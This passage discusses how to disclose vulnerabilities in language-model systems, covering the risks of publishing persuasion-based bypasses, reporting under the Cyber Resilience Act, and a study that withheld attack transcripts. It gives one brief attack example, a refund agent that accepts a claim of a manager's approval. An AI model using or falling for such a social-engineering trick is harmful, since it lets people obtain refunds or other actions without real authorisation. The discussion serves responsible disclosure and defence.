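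Secrecy is more difficult. An advisory that describes a memory error usually leaves an attacker with work to do, but one that describes how to persuade a model can give away nearly the whole attack. Anyone who reads that the refund agent accepts claims about a manager's approval can try it immediately. The description is harmless once the server checks the date. If the vendor has only retrained the model, publication could give the attack to thousands of people who can each make several attempts.

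Reporting to the authorities carries less of this risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, officials share information about a vulnerability that has no remedy only with those who need it, and ENISA adds an entry to the public European database only after a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees. But manufacturers still have to warn users, and a warning specific enough to be useful may reveal the trick. In a wider flaw-reporting network, a report could leak from more places. FLARE-AI's designers acknowledge that collected flaw reports could attract attackers, and each recipient will keep copies even though the designers' own server does not.

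*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, published its methods, scoring rules, summary results and cleaned-up prompts, but withheld the details most likely to help an attacker. The researchers gave complete transcripts only to the affected companies and, in confidence, to peer reviewers. They can also provide a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld files so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody has altered them. A vendor could take the same approach to a bypass it can't close. It could publish the dates, the number of tests, and the success rates before and after its changes, and share the prompts only with people who have to repeat the measurements.
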